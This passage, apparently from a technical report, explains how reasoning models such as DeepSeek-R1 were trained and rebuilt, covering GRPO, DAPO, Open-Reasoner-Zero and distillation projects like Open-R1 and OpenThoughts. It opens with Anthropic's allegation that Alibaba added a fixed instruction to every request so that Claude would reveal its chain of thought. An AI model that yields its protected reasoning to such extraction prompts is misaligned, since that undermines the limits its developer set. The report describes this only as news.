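Anthropic said that Alibaba's accounts added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude reveal its chain of thought, and that Alibaba used the results to fine-tune three generations of Qwen. It accused Moonshot of secretly sending its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's. In the same week, the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

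Some evidence now comes from outside Anthropic and the US government. A Reuters report of November 26, 2026, carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. This is consistent with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution's comment in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation should hurt soonest in post-training for intermediate releases. The Reuters sources are anonymous, but if they are right, both companies had come to rely on rivals' outputs.

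There is fairly strong evidence that several Chinese developers collected Claude's outputs in bulk, but only weak public evidence that K3's performance is due to Fable.

A developer that did this has an obvious reason to withhold its fine-tuning data. It would also have reason to withhold its reward rules if a rival's model did the grading, but little reason to withhold the rest of its training code. This motive also doesn't explain why American companies that nobody has accused keep the same things private. A developer that had never used Claude would have trouble proving it, because publishing its data would expose it to copyright claims.

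### Purchased data

Commercial developers also buy training data. Timbers says that people at these companies ask data vendors for whatever they need, and that research groups such as Ai2 don't have the budget to do the same. It is fairly safe to infer that vendors forbid customers from publishing the data, since they would struggle to sell a dataset that was already online. Such contracts would explain why developers withhold prompts and human comparisons, as well as reward rules when the vendor supplies tasks with a grader attached. They wouldn't stop a developer from releasing code its own staff wrote or describing the data it bought.

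### Fear of helping attackers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that once a company releases weights it can no longer withdraw access, add safeguards or prevent misuse. This is a reason to keep weights private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the recipe after publishing them, because an attacker can already test the model in private and retrain it to stop refusing.

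Some of the data itself may still be dangerous. Prompts for testing whether a model will help with weapons could contain useful instructions, and the rules for scoring the answers might point to the most useful ones. Math problems and their grading code carry no comparable risk. Whether publishing alignment methods would help attackers more than defenders is a wider policy question.

### Government content rules

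China requires public AI services to follow political content rules, and a developer's training data could show how it applies them. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, and guesses that this was probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects. Publishing such examples would in effect publish a list of topics to avoid, and reward rules that penalised the wrong political answer would be at least as awkward to release. But these examples are presumably a small part of the training data, and a developer could leave them out and publish the rest.

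### The work of writing it down

Developers constantly change a recipe while they are using it. Timbers describes a researcher who keeps updating the base model and the reinforcement learning setup and rerunning the training, and says the most complicated part is "writing down the history and tracing everything". Lambert adds that a recipe is fairly stable once it exists but hard to rebuild from scratch. Both are drawing on their experience helping to build Olmo 3, whose team did publish its work.

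The work of preparing a release explains incomplete histories and some missing code. A company's training code may depend on internal systems that outsiders don't have, and cleaning it up takes engineers away from the next model. But Ai2 released its training code with far fewer resources than Alibaba or Meta. The extra work is also a poor excuse for withholding the final list of prompts or the reward program, because both had to exist as files before the training could run.

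## What was missing from DeepSeek-R1's report, and what did it take to rebuild the training?

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 described the order of the training stages, the reinforcement learning formula and the kinds of reward. It left out the training data, the training code and most of the settings. Within about two months, two teams in China had matched the results of one of DeepSeek's smaller experiments. Both had to find workable settings by experiment, and their recipes differ from each other and from DeepSeek's.

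### The pipeline in the January report

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base, its 671-billion-parameter base model, without fine-tuning it first. A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Over thousands of training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0. Its chains of thought grew much longer, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

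With R1, DeepSeek tried to keep the ability and fix the writing. It trained the model in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on "thousands" of long, readable chains of thought. It tried several ways of getting them, including collecting R1-Zero's better outputs and having people clean them up.
2. **Reinforcement learning for reasoning.** This repeated R1-Zero's training on mathematics, code, science and logic, with an extra reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. The extra reward slightly lowered the model's scores.
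3. **Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** The model from stage 2 answered each prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable answers, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. Then it went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set, so the stage 2 model survived only through the examples it had written.
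4. **Reinforcement learning for everything.** DeepSeek used rules to score mathematics, code and logic, and reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness.

The finished R1 scored 79.8 on the 2024 AIME, about level with OpenAI's o1 at 79.2.

DeepSeek also described two methods that hadn't worked for it. One used a model to score each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through possible steps the way game-playing programs search through moves. Companies rarely publish their failures, and publishing these probably saved other teams some money.

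A side experiment in the report mattered most for replication. To test whether a smaller model could learn to reason by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek ran R1-Zero's training for more than 10,000 steps on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba that anyone can download. The resulting model scored 47.0 on the 2024 AIME. (Fine-tuning the same base model on R1's answers gave 72.6.) Many more outsiders could afford to train a model with 32 billion parameters than one with 671 billion, so 47 became the score for replications to match.

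### How GRPO works

DeepSeek did publish its reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as a formula. For each question q, the model writes a group of G answers, o_1 to o_G, and a program gives each answer a reward, r_i. Training then tries to increase

J = E[ (1/G) Σ_i ( min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) ]

where

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

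ρ_i = π(o_i | q) / π_old(o_i | q)

A_i, the "advantage", measures how much better an answer did than the other answers to the same question. The ratio ρ_i compares the current model with the slightly older version that wrote the answer, and is 1.1 if the current model is 10% more likely to write it. Clipping stops the formula from rewarding changes beyond a set range. If ε is 0.2, the formula gives no further credit for a good answer once that answer has become 20% more likely. The KL term penalizes drifting away from a reference model, as in preference training.

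An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), evaluates answers against the prediction of a second network, called a critic, which is usually as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it needs no critic and saves a lot of memory and computing.

Suppose the model tries the dice problem four times and gets the correct answer, 5/36, once. The reward is 1 for the correct answer and −1 for each of the three wrong ones, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The correct answer's advantage is 1.5/0.87, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.5/0.87, or about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answer more likely and that of the wrong answers less likely. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

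If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With GRPO, the model can learn only from questions it gets right some of the time, and these questions change as it improves.

The formula still leaves some decisions to the programmer. For example, many statistics libraries calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of values, which would change the advantages above to 1.5 and −0.5. This choice only makes the updates a little smaller, so it is probably harmless, but other choices turned out to matter a great deal.

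### What DeepSeek left out, and what it added after peer review

The January report gives no values for the group size G, the clipping range ε, the penalty weight β or the learning rate. It also omits the number and source of the questions used for reinforcement learning.

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the report with a long supplement. According to Scientific American, R1 appears to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to referees' comments, including the kinds of data it had used. The table compares the January text with the *Nature* version.

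| Part of the recipe | January 2025 | After peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning questions | Subject areas | Numbers by subject, such as 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science, with a description of each set |
| Fine-tuning examples | About 800,000 | 804,745, with numbers and average lengths by subject, and three examples in full |
| Cold-start examples | "Thousands", with a list of approaches | The procedure step by step, with some of the prompts |
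| Tests for checking code | Mentioned | How DeepSeek generated and filtered them |
| Instructions to the models that judged answers | No | Yes |
| Settings for the Qwen2.5-32B run | Only "over 10K steps" | Learning rate, group size, penalty weight, batch size and length limit |
| Training cost | No | $294,000 |
| Complete training data | No | No |
| Training code | No | No |

The supplement adds much that the January text had skipped, including how DeepSeek got its tests for code. In January, DeepSeek explained only that it checked a program's output against predefined test cases, so an outside team would have had to invent a way to get them. The supplement describes a procedure that such a team could copy. Because the contest websites don't publish their tests, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from one site and 2,504 from another, and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs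 to generate tests. DeepSeek then removed tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught wrong ones.

DeepSeek also reports in the supplement that it started with base models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and that neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers got longer, they tended to repeat themselves. Reinforcement learning began to work well only when DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion parameters and up. This warning would have been useful in January to outside teams, which often start with small models to save money. It isn't a firm rule, though, as DeepSeek also reports that a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3 on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 updates.

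Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who refereed the paper, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". That is fair for the method but less so for the materials, because the public still didn't get the full data. In the expanded text, DeepSeek announces the release of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but gives "xxx" in place of the web address and notes that the data was attached for the review. The referees may therefore have had data that other researchers didn't. The only code DeepSeek lists as released is for running the model.

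The $294,000 covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 processors at an assumed rent of $2 an hour: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1. It leaves out the base model, which cost roughly $6 million, and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on a different kind of chip. It apparently also leaves out the failed methods, the annotators and the researchers' salaries. The figure is roughly what someone would pay to repeat the final runs if they already had the base model, the data, the code and the right settings, but a team working from the January report had only the base model.

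### DAPO: from 30 to 50

The best account of what it took to fill the gaps comes from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, working with Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. In March 2025, Yu, Zhang and colleagues reported in *DAPO* that they had trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and reached only 30 on the 2024 AIME, 17 points below DeepSeek's result from the same base model. They noted that other groups had had similar trouble, and suggested that DeepSeek's report might have left out essential details.

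They then changed the training one step at a time:

| Training recipe | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 |
| + Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + Gradually penalise very long answers | 41 |
| + Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + Replace questions with all-right or all-wrong answers | 50 |
| *DeepSeek's run, for comparison* | *47* |

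**Leaving cut-off answers out of the update** added six points and made training noticeably more stable. The team's plain GRPO run had counted these answers as wrong, which can train a model to avoid sound but long reasoning.

**Raising the upper clipping limit** countered what they call entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. During plain GRPO it dropped quickly, until the model was writing nearly the same answer every time. That left the model few new approaches to learn from. More of its advantages would also have been zero, because near-identical answers earn identical rewards.

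The team blamed the clipping range. With ε at 0.2, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the formula stops rewarding the increase. Training therefore easily reinforces tokens the model already favors, but an unusual step that turns out to help, such as going back to check an earlier line, becomes more likely only slowly. Even if such a token's probability rose by the full 20% each time the model generated new answers, it would need 22 rounds to get from 1% to 50%. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28, which cuts this to 16 rounds. They left the lower limit at 0.2 because widening it would have let training push some tokens' probabilities down to zero.

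**Gradually penalising very long answers** dealt with a side effect of the first fix. Once the program ignored answers that ran out of space, nothing discouraged the model from producing needlessly long ones. The new rule subtracted nothing from an answer's score up to 16,384 tokens, then a penalty that grew steadily to 1 at the 20,480-token limit. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between, would earn 0.5 instead of 1.

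**Giving every token equal weight** means averaging over all the tokens at once. The version of GRPO that the team started from averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learns too little from long, good reasoning and from the penalty on long answers full of repetition and gibberish. Equal weighting fixes both problems. It added only one point, but Yu and colleagues kept it because answer length then grew in a healthier way.

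**Replacing questions with all-right or all-wrong answers** made the largest difference, eight points. As the model improved, it answered more and more questions correctly on every attempt, which gave those answers advantages of zero. A batch of 512 questions might therefore contain far fewer that could teach the model anything, making the updates weaker and noisier. The fix was to generate answers to extra questions, discarding any group that was all right or all wrong, until the batch was full. Ai2's filter for Olmo 3 had a similar purpose but ran once, before training, whereas this one uses the current version of the model throughout training. The extra generation hardly lengthened training, because the model needed fewer steps.

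The resulting algorithm, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), is named after two of these fixes. The full recipe has two other differences that aren't in the table. The team dropped the KL penalty, reasoning that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. It also prepared its 17,000 mathematics questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, a language model rewrote the question to say that the answer has the form k − m√n and ask for k + m + n, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. The dice question might have asked for the sum of its answer's numerator and denominator, 41. A checker is very unlikely to misread a whole number, so the model doesn't lose rewards for writing a correct answer in an unexpected form.

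Yu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if the same recipe were run twice. They averaged each score over 32 attempts at every problem, which removes most of the randomness in the answers but doesn't account for randomness in training. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. They also added the fixes in one order, and a fix may be worth more or less without the ones before it. The rise from 30 to 50 is far too big to be noise, but the one-point gain from token weighting could easily be.

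The three-point lead over DeepSeek doesn't mean much either, because the two teams tested their models with different sampling settings, and DeepSeek trained its model on code and science as well as mathematics.

Yu and colleagues showed that their recipe is sufficient to reach DeepSeek's level, but the settings DeepSeek published six months later suggest that it used a different one. DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty never kept the model close to its starting point for long. The January report doesn't mention this, and someone who followed its formula with a fixed reference model would have constrained the model much more than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek also allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, so it presumably cut off fewer of them than ByteDance did at 20,480 or less, and may have had less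 need for the fix that gave DAPO its first six points.

DeepSeek had therefore omitted important details, as suspected, though not necessarily the ones ByteDance found. Some of the gap between 30 and 47 may also have come from differences in the training questions, which neither side could compare.

Rebuilding the training was expensive and took a large team. The paper names 37 contributors, 18 of whom worked on infrastructure, and one of China's largest technology companies paid many of them. Yu and colleagues don't report how much computing they used, but they released their code and data, so the next team could start from their score of 50.

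### Open-Reasoner-Zero: a simpler recipe

A second group, from the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached almost the same score with a simpler training recipe. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also started from Qwen2.5-32B, and scored 48.1 on the 2024 AIME against DeepSeek's 47.0. It was slightly ahead on 500 mathematics problems (92.2 to 91.6) and on graduate-level science questions (55.5 to 55.0). Leads this small don't show that the model is better, but matching DeepSeek on three tests is better evidence of a successful rebuild than matching it on one.

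Hu and colleagues used PPO, the older algorithm, with a critic. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They did not reward correct formatting, because they found that the base model picked up the format very quickly from the prompt. Their prompt is almost the same as the one in DeepSeek's report, so disclosure clearly saved work here. They used no KL penalty. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, both usual ways of adding one slowed training and gave worse results.

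The setting that mattered most was a number called λ, which controls how PPO spreads credit over the tokens of an answer. PPO has to decide how much each token contributed to a reward that only arrives at the end. It can rely on the reward itself or on the critic's running predictions, and λ sets the balance. Each step back from the end multiplies the weight of the final reward by λ. At the usual value of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets only 0.6% of the final reward's weight, and in a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens, the early reasoning gets practically none. Those tokens learn only from the critic's guesses, which are poor at first. At λ = 1 the formula reduces to

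A_t = R − V(s_t)

where R is the final reward and V(s_t) is the critic's prediction at token t. Every token is then judged by how the whole answer turned out. Hu and colleagues found that training was stable at 1 and unstable at 0.95.

DeepSeek's expanded text includes the same finding. On a mathematics test with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly as well at 1. DeepSeek may have known this in January or run the comparison later for the referees, but either way Hu and colleagues had to discover it themselves.

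They also had to assemble their own questions. Training on 7,500 problems from a standard academic set soon stopped improving the model, while training on a larger and more varied collection kept improving it. Their final set had about 129,000 questions. Some came from public collections, including one by Open-R1, another project to rebuild R1, and programs generated the others. After 1,100 steps, they picked out about 13,000 questions that the model had answered correctly in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts, and trained on those for another 100 steps.

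With DeepSeek's later disclosures, the three runs on the same base model can be set side by side:

| Setting | DeepSeek | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | Modified GRPO | PPO |
| Subjects | Mathematics, code, science | Mathematics | Mathematics and reasoning puzzles |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Answers per round | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
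| Updates per round | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| KL penalty | Small, with a moving reference | None | None |
| 2024 AIME | 47.0 | 50 | 48.1 |

Hu and colleagues kept ε at 0.2 in both directions, and the number of updates per round probably explains why they didn't need ByteDance's clipping fix. Clipping only matters once the model has moved away from the version that wrote the answers. They generated fresh answers after every update, so the ratio ρ stayed at about 1 and there was nothing to clip. ByteDance made 16 updates on each batch of answers, so the model could drift, and this schedule may have helped cause the problem that raising the clipping limit was meant to fix.

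The table also changes the meaning of *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s claim to have matched DeepSeek in a tenth of the training steps, because Hu and colleagues used far more answers in each step. They used 8,192 answers per step for about 1,200 steps, or nearly 10 million in total. DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 512 answers per step, so 10,000 steps would be about 5 million. By this count, Hu and colleagues used almost twice as many answers as DeepSeek, though nobody outside DeepSeek could have worked this out in March 2025. ByteDance's claim to have needed half of DeepSeek's steps is a fairer comparison, since its steps also used 512 answers each, but it doesn't count the answers that the program generated and threw away.

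Both teams rebuilt only one side experiment, which used reinforcement learning alone on a model about a twentieth of R1's size. Neither attempted the cold start, the fine-tuning on 800,000 examples or the final round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their models scored 48 and 50 on the AIME, far below R1's 79.8. Both also depended on a Qwen base model whose training data is secret, and Qwen models have peculiarities that make them unusually responsive to this kind of training. Later attempts were larger, and by July 2026 *Ring-Zero* (2026) was scaling up R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters.

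### Conflicting advice

As more teams published their fixes, a newcomer faced a different problem. There was plenty of advice, and much of it was contradictory. Three disagreements concern the GRPO formula itself:

- GRPO compares each reward with the spread of rewards for the same question. The developers of another algorithm, REINFORCE++, recommend using the whole batch.
- GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The developers of a variant called Dr. GRPO recommend leaving that out.
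- GRPO averages within each answer first. ByteDance recommends averaging over all tokens.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, suspected that these recommendations clashed because each team had used different models, data and starting points. The group, from Alibaba and several universities, tested the techniques one at a time in a single software framework. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an already post-trained version. They trained the models on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 questions each and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems.

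Most techniques helped only in some conditions. Averaging over all tokens worked well on base models but did little for models that had already been post-trained. Ignoring cut-off answers helped when the reasoning was short or medium in length but had limited value when it was very long. This may partly explain why the same change gained ByteDance six points but gave Ai2 no consistent gain on Olmo 3.

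The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation has a similar resolution. Suppose a model answers an easy question 16 times and gets it wrong once. The rewards are almost all the same, so their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives the wrong answer an advantage of about −3.9. On a question the model gets right half the time, each wrong answer has an advantage of only −1, so the mistake on the easy question is weighted almost four times as heavily. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the standard deviation made training more stable on easy data, where such isolated mistakes are common.

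They recommended only two techniques, a combination they call Lite PPO. The first subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a group with nearly identical rewards can't produce a huge advantage. The second averages the loss over all tokens. On their models, Lite PPO beat both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe on average over the six tests.

That doesn't show that ByteDance's other fixes were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues trained much smaller models and limited answers to 8,192 tokens, less than half of ByteDance's limit, so problems caused by very long answers would have been less likely to appear. Their main finding is that advice about reinforcement learning often fails to carry over to a new setup, which presumably applies to Lite PPO too. This also limits how far a published method can replace the original configuration, because a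 developer's settings work in combination for one model and one dataset, and any one of them may fail for an outsider using a different model or different questions.

More recently, the Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 reports gave opposite advice on temperature, one to lower it during training and the other to raise it. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the less likely token's probability rises to about 0.14 at 1.2 and falls to about 0.025 at 0.6. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run and Open-Reasoner-Zero both used a temperature of 1. Hu and colleagues settled on that value after trying 0.6 and 1.2 in an early test.

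Both companies could be right about their own models. If a model's answers become too similar during training, a higher temperature should restore some variety. If the answers stay varied or become erratic, a lower temperature should help the model settle into its best methods. An outsider would need to know how entropy changed during each company's run to choose between the two settings without trying both.

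## Can outsiders copy a model's reasoning from its outputs instead?

Outsiders can copy much of a reasoning model's ability by fine-tuning a smaller model on its answers, without knowing how its developer trained it. Most of the teams that set out to replicate R1 used this method, a form of distillation, because it is much cheaper and easier than reinforcement learning. By mid-2025 they had matched the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but they had learned little about how DeepSeek trained R1.

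### How distillation from answers works

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on the roughly 800,000 examples it had made while training R1. It released the six models and kept the examples. But anyone could download R1, and its licence allowed distillation, so other teams could make examples of their own. The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect problems with known answers.
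2. Have R1 or another open reasoning model (the teacher) solve each one, and save its chain of thought along with its answer.
3. Check the final answers with a program and throw out the wrong ones.
4. Fine-tune a smaller model (the student) to reproduce the rest.

Given the dice problem, R1 might list the five ways to roll an eight, count the 36 possible rolls, check its list for a missing pair, and answer 5/36. The student learns to write all of these steps, including the check.

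The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, fits on one line:

L = −log p_S(ŷ | x) = −Σ_t log p_S(ŷ_t | x, ŷ_1 … ŷ_{t−1})

Here x is the problem, ŷ is the teacher's text, and p_S is the probability the student gives to that text. A token that the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so training has the strongest effect on steps the student would rarely have taken itself.

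*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu et al., 2026) shows where this formula comes from. Ideally, the student would match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. There are far too many possible answers to add up, so teams sample one and treat it as the only answer the teacher could have given. This approximation is crude, but it requires only text. The token-by-token distillation that DeepSeek and Xiaomi use on their specialists also requires the teacher's probabilities, and is harder to apply if the two models divide text into different tokens.

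### Open-R1

The company Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, started the best-known replication project within days of R1's release. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) set out three steps:

1. Rebuild DeepSeek's distilled models, using answers from R1.
2. Rebuild the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would probably need large new sets of problems.
3. Take a base model through several stages of training to a finished reasoning model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

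The project completed the first step in May 2025. A year later, its page still marked only that step as complete, although the project had published code for GRPO.

Its first large dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, came out in February 2025 and has 220,000 mathematics entries distilled from R1. In May it released Mixture-of-Thoughts, with 350,000 checked chains of thought in mathematics, code and science. That is less than half the number DeepSeek used, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it did about as well as DeepSeek's:

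| Test | Open-R1's 7B model | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Hugging Face ran both models itself. If it had instead compared Open-R1 with the 55.5 that DeepSeek reported for its own model on the AIME, Open-R1 would have seemed to fall short. Outsiders couldn't repeat DeepSeek's measurement exactly, because DeepSeek disclosed only that it had sampled between 4 and 64 answers per question.

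The work needed fairly little hardware. The team ran R1 on 16 H100 processors to generate answers and set up its training commands for a single machine with eight.

### OpenThoughts

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), by fifty researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington, the start-up Bespoke Labs and many other institutions, is the most thorough study of the method. It describes several generations of public datasets. The third, OpenThoughts2-1M, had about a million examples, of which 600,000 came from Open-R1's mathematics data. Fine-tuning on it produced OpenThinker2-32B, the first model trained on public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. OpenThinker2-32B scored about six points higher on the 2025 AIME.

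After reaching that result, the team ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices in the process matter. In each, it changed one step, made 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged the model's scores over eight tests of mathematics, code and science. It kept the best option for each step before moving on to the next.

| Step | Options compared | Choice | Effect on the average score |
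|---|---|---|---|
| Find questions | 62 sources | The best one or two per subject | 38.8 for the best code source, 21.6 for the worst |
| Mix sources | 1 to 16 per subject | No more than two | 41.3 for two code sources, 36.4 for sixteen |
| Filter questions | Difficulty, length of a model's answer, older text filters | The hardest code questions; mathematics and science questions with the longest answers | About 4 to 6 points better than choosing at random |
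| Sample answers | 1, 4 or 16 per question | 16 | Little difference for the same number of examples |
| Filter answers | Correctness, length, language and others | No filter | In mathematics, 41.9 with no filter, 40.0 with GPT checking the answers |
| Choose a teacher | R1, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ-32B | For code, 44.2 with QwQ, 42.3 with R1 |

The source of the questions mattered most, but there was no simple rule for finding a good source. A set of mathematics questions written by a language model did as well as one written by people. Sampling 16 answers to each question helped mainly by letting the team make a much larger dataset from the same questions.

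Checking the answers, the third of the usual four steps, was nearly unnecessary. On an earlier dataset, it lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1 to 64.5. Presumably a chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer still contains plenty of good reasoning. Removing questions that asked for a proof, which a program can't easily check, also made the 7-billion-parameter model worse.

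Student models learned the most from QwQ-32B, even though R1 was the slightly stronger model, scoring 65.3 to QwQ-32B's 64.2 across twelve tests.

The recipe is less certain because the team judged each dataset by its average over all subjects, so a code dataset could be chosen for raising science scores. In a separate test, models trained on two code datasets scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. When the team added the same science data to each dataset, both models scored 52.7. The team may therefore have chosen some datasets for benefits that disappear in the final mixture.

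The final dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 55.3 over twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. On the 2025 AIME, which the team had held back during its experiments, the model scored 53.3 and DeepSeek's scored 38.0.

A small part of the overall lead comes from a measurement problem on one test, GPQA Diamond. The OpenThoughts paper gives DeepSeek's model a score of 33.2 in one table and 48.8 in another, while Hugging Face measured 50.5 and DeepSeek reported 49.1. Using DeepSeek's figure instead of 33.2 would cut the lead on that test from 20.5 points to about 5, but would reduce the average lead only from 12.4 points to about 11.

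### How many examples does it take?

These projects collected hundreds of thousands of examples, but two others from early 2025, LIMO and s1, used only 817 and 1,000, chosen for difficulty and quality. Training on either set made Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model reason at length and solve many more competition problems.

So few examples can't teach a model much mathematics. They more likely train it to apply what it has already learned, working step by step and taking time to correct its mistakes. Most of its ability would then come from the original model, whose training data Alibaba hasn't released.

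Fine-tuning on larger sets of examples does raise scores. In the OpenThoughts tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 15.0 on the 2024 AIME to 54.3 after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, and to 69.0 with all 1.2 million. In one set of tests, s1's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 35.0 on the same exam, against 55.0 for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 800 times as many examples. The method also works on models from outside Alibaba. The 100,000 OpenThoughts examples took Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 4.7 to 37.0.

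The length of the chains matters too. Guha and colleagues cut the passages where the teacher reconsiders, which typically begin with "wait", from 12,000 examples. The average chain shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3.

### A result from 2026

By January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud had used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is much smaller than R1. The Qwen model scored 88.5 on the 2024 AIME, beating R1's original score of 79.8, and 83.3 on the 2025 exam.

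They made three changes to the usual method, each meant to fix a weakness in training on one sampled answer:

- **Temperature.** The student trains first on answers the teacher wrote at a low temperature, which are more alike and easier to learn, and then on more varied answers from a higher one. In a test with 50,000 mathematics answers, the varied ones were harder to fit but gave a better student, by 1.4 points on the 2024 AIME and 4.2 on the 2025 one.
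- **Choice of answers.** The team favoured answers that the teacher rated as likely and the student as unlikely. This requires probabilities as well as text, so it is easiest with a teacher whose weights are public.
- **Practice on the student's own mistakes.** A student that has only ever continued the teacher's text can get lost after its own first error. The team had the student write answers, cut them off at random points and had the teacher finish them. The student then trained on the good ones.

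Yan and colleagues say their 448,000 examples are an order of magnitude fewer than most open projects use. That is an exaggeration, since OpenThoughts3 is less than three times as large and Open-R1's final set is smaller than theirs. They also call their model fully open-source because they released its weights and training data. But OpenAI hasn't published the training data for the teacher, and Alibaba hasn't published it for the already post-trained model that the student started from. Much of the 88.5 may come from the teacher or from that starting model.

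### What a distilled model replicates

Open-R1 and OpenThoughts convincingly replicated DeepSeek's distilled models, but not R1 itself. Their recipes don't show which problems, rewards or settings made R1 able to reason, because R1's training was finished before the answers they use were sampled. Similarly, student models learn more from QwQ than from a slightly stronger model, but nobody outside Alibaba can check what in QwQ's training made the difference.

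Training on a model's outputs, or distillation, works well for someone who just wants a capable small model. In DeepSeek's own comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning. But student models usually perform worse than their teachers, so distillation is unlikely to produce a better model than any already available to download. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3, nine points below its teacher, QwQ, though it was also much smaller.

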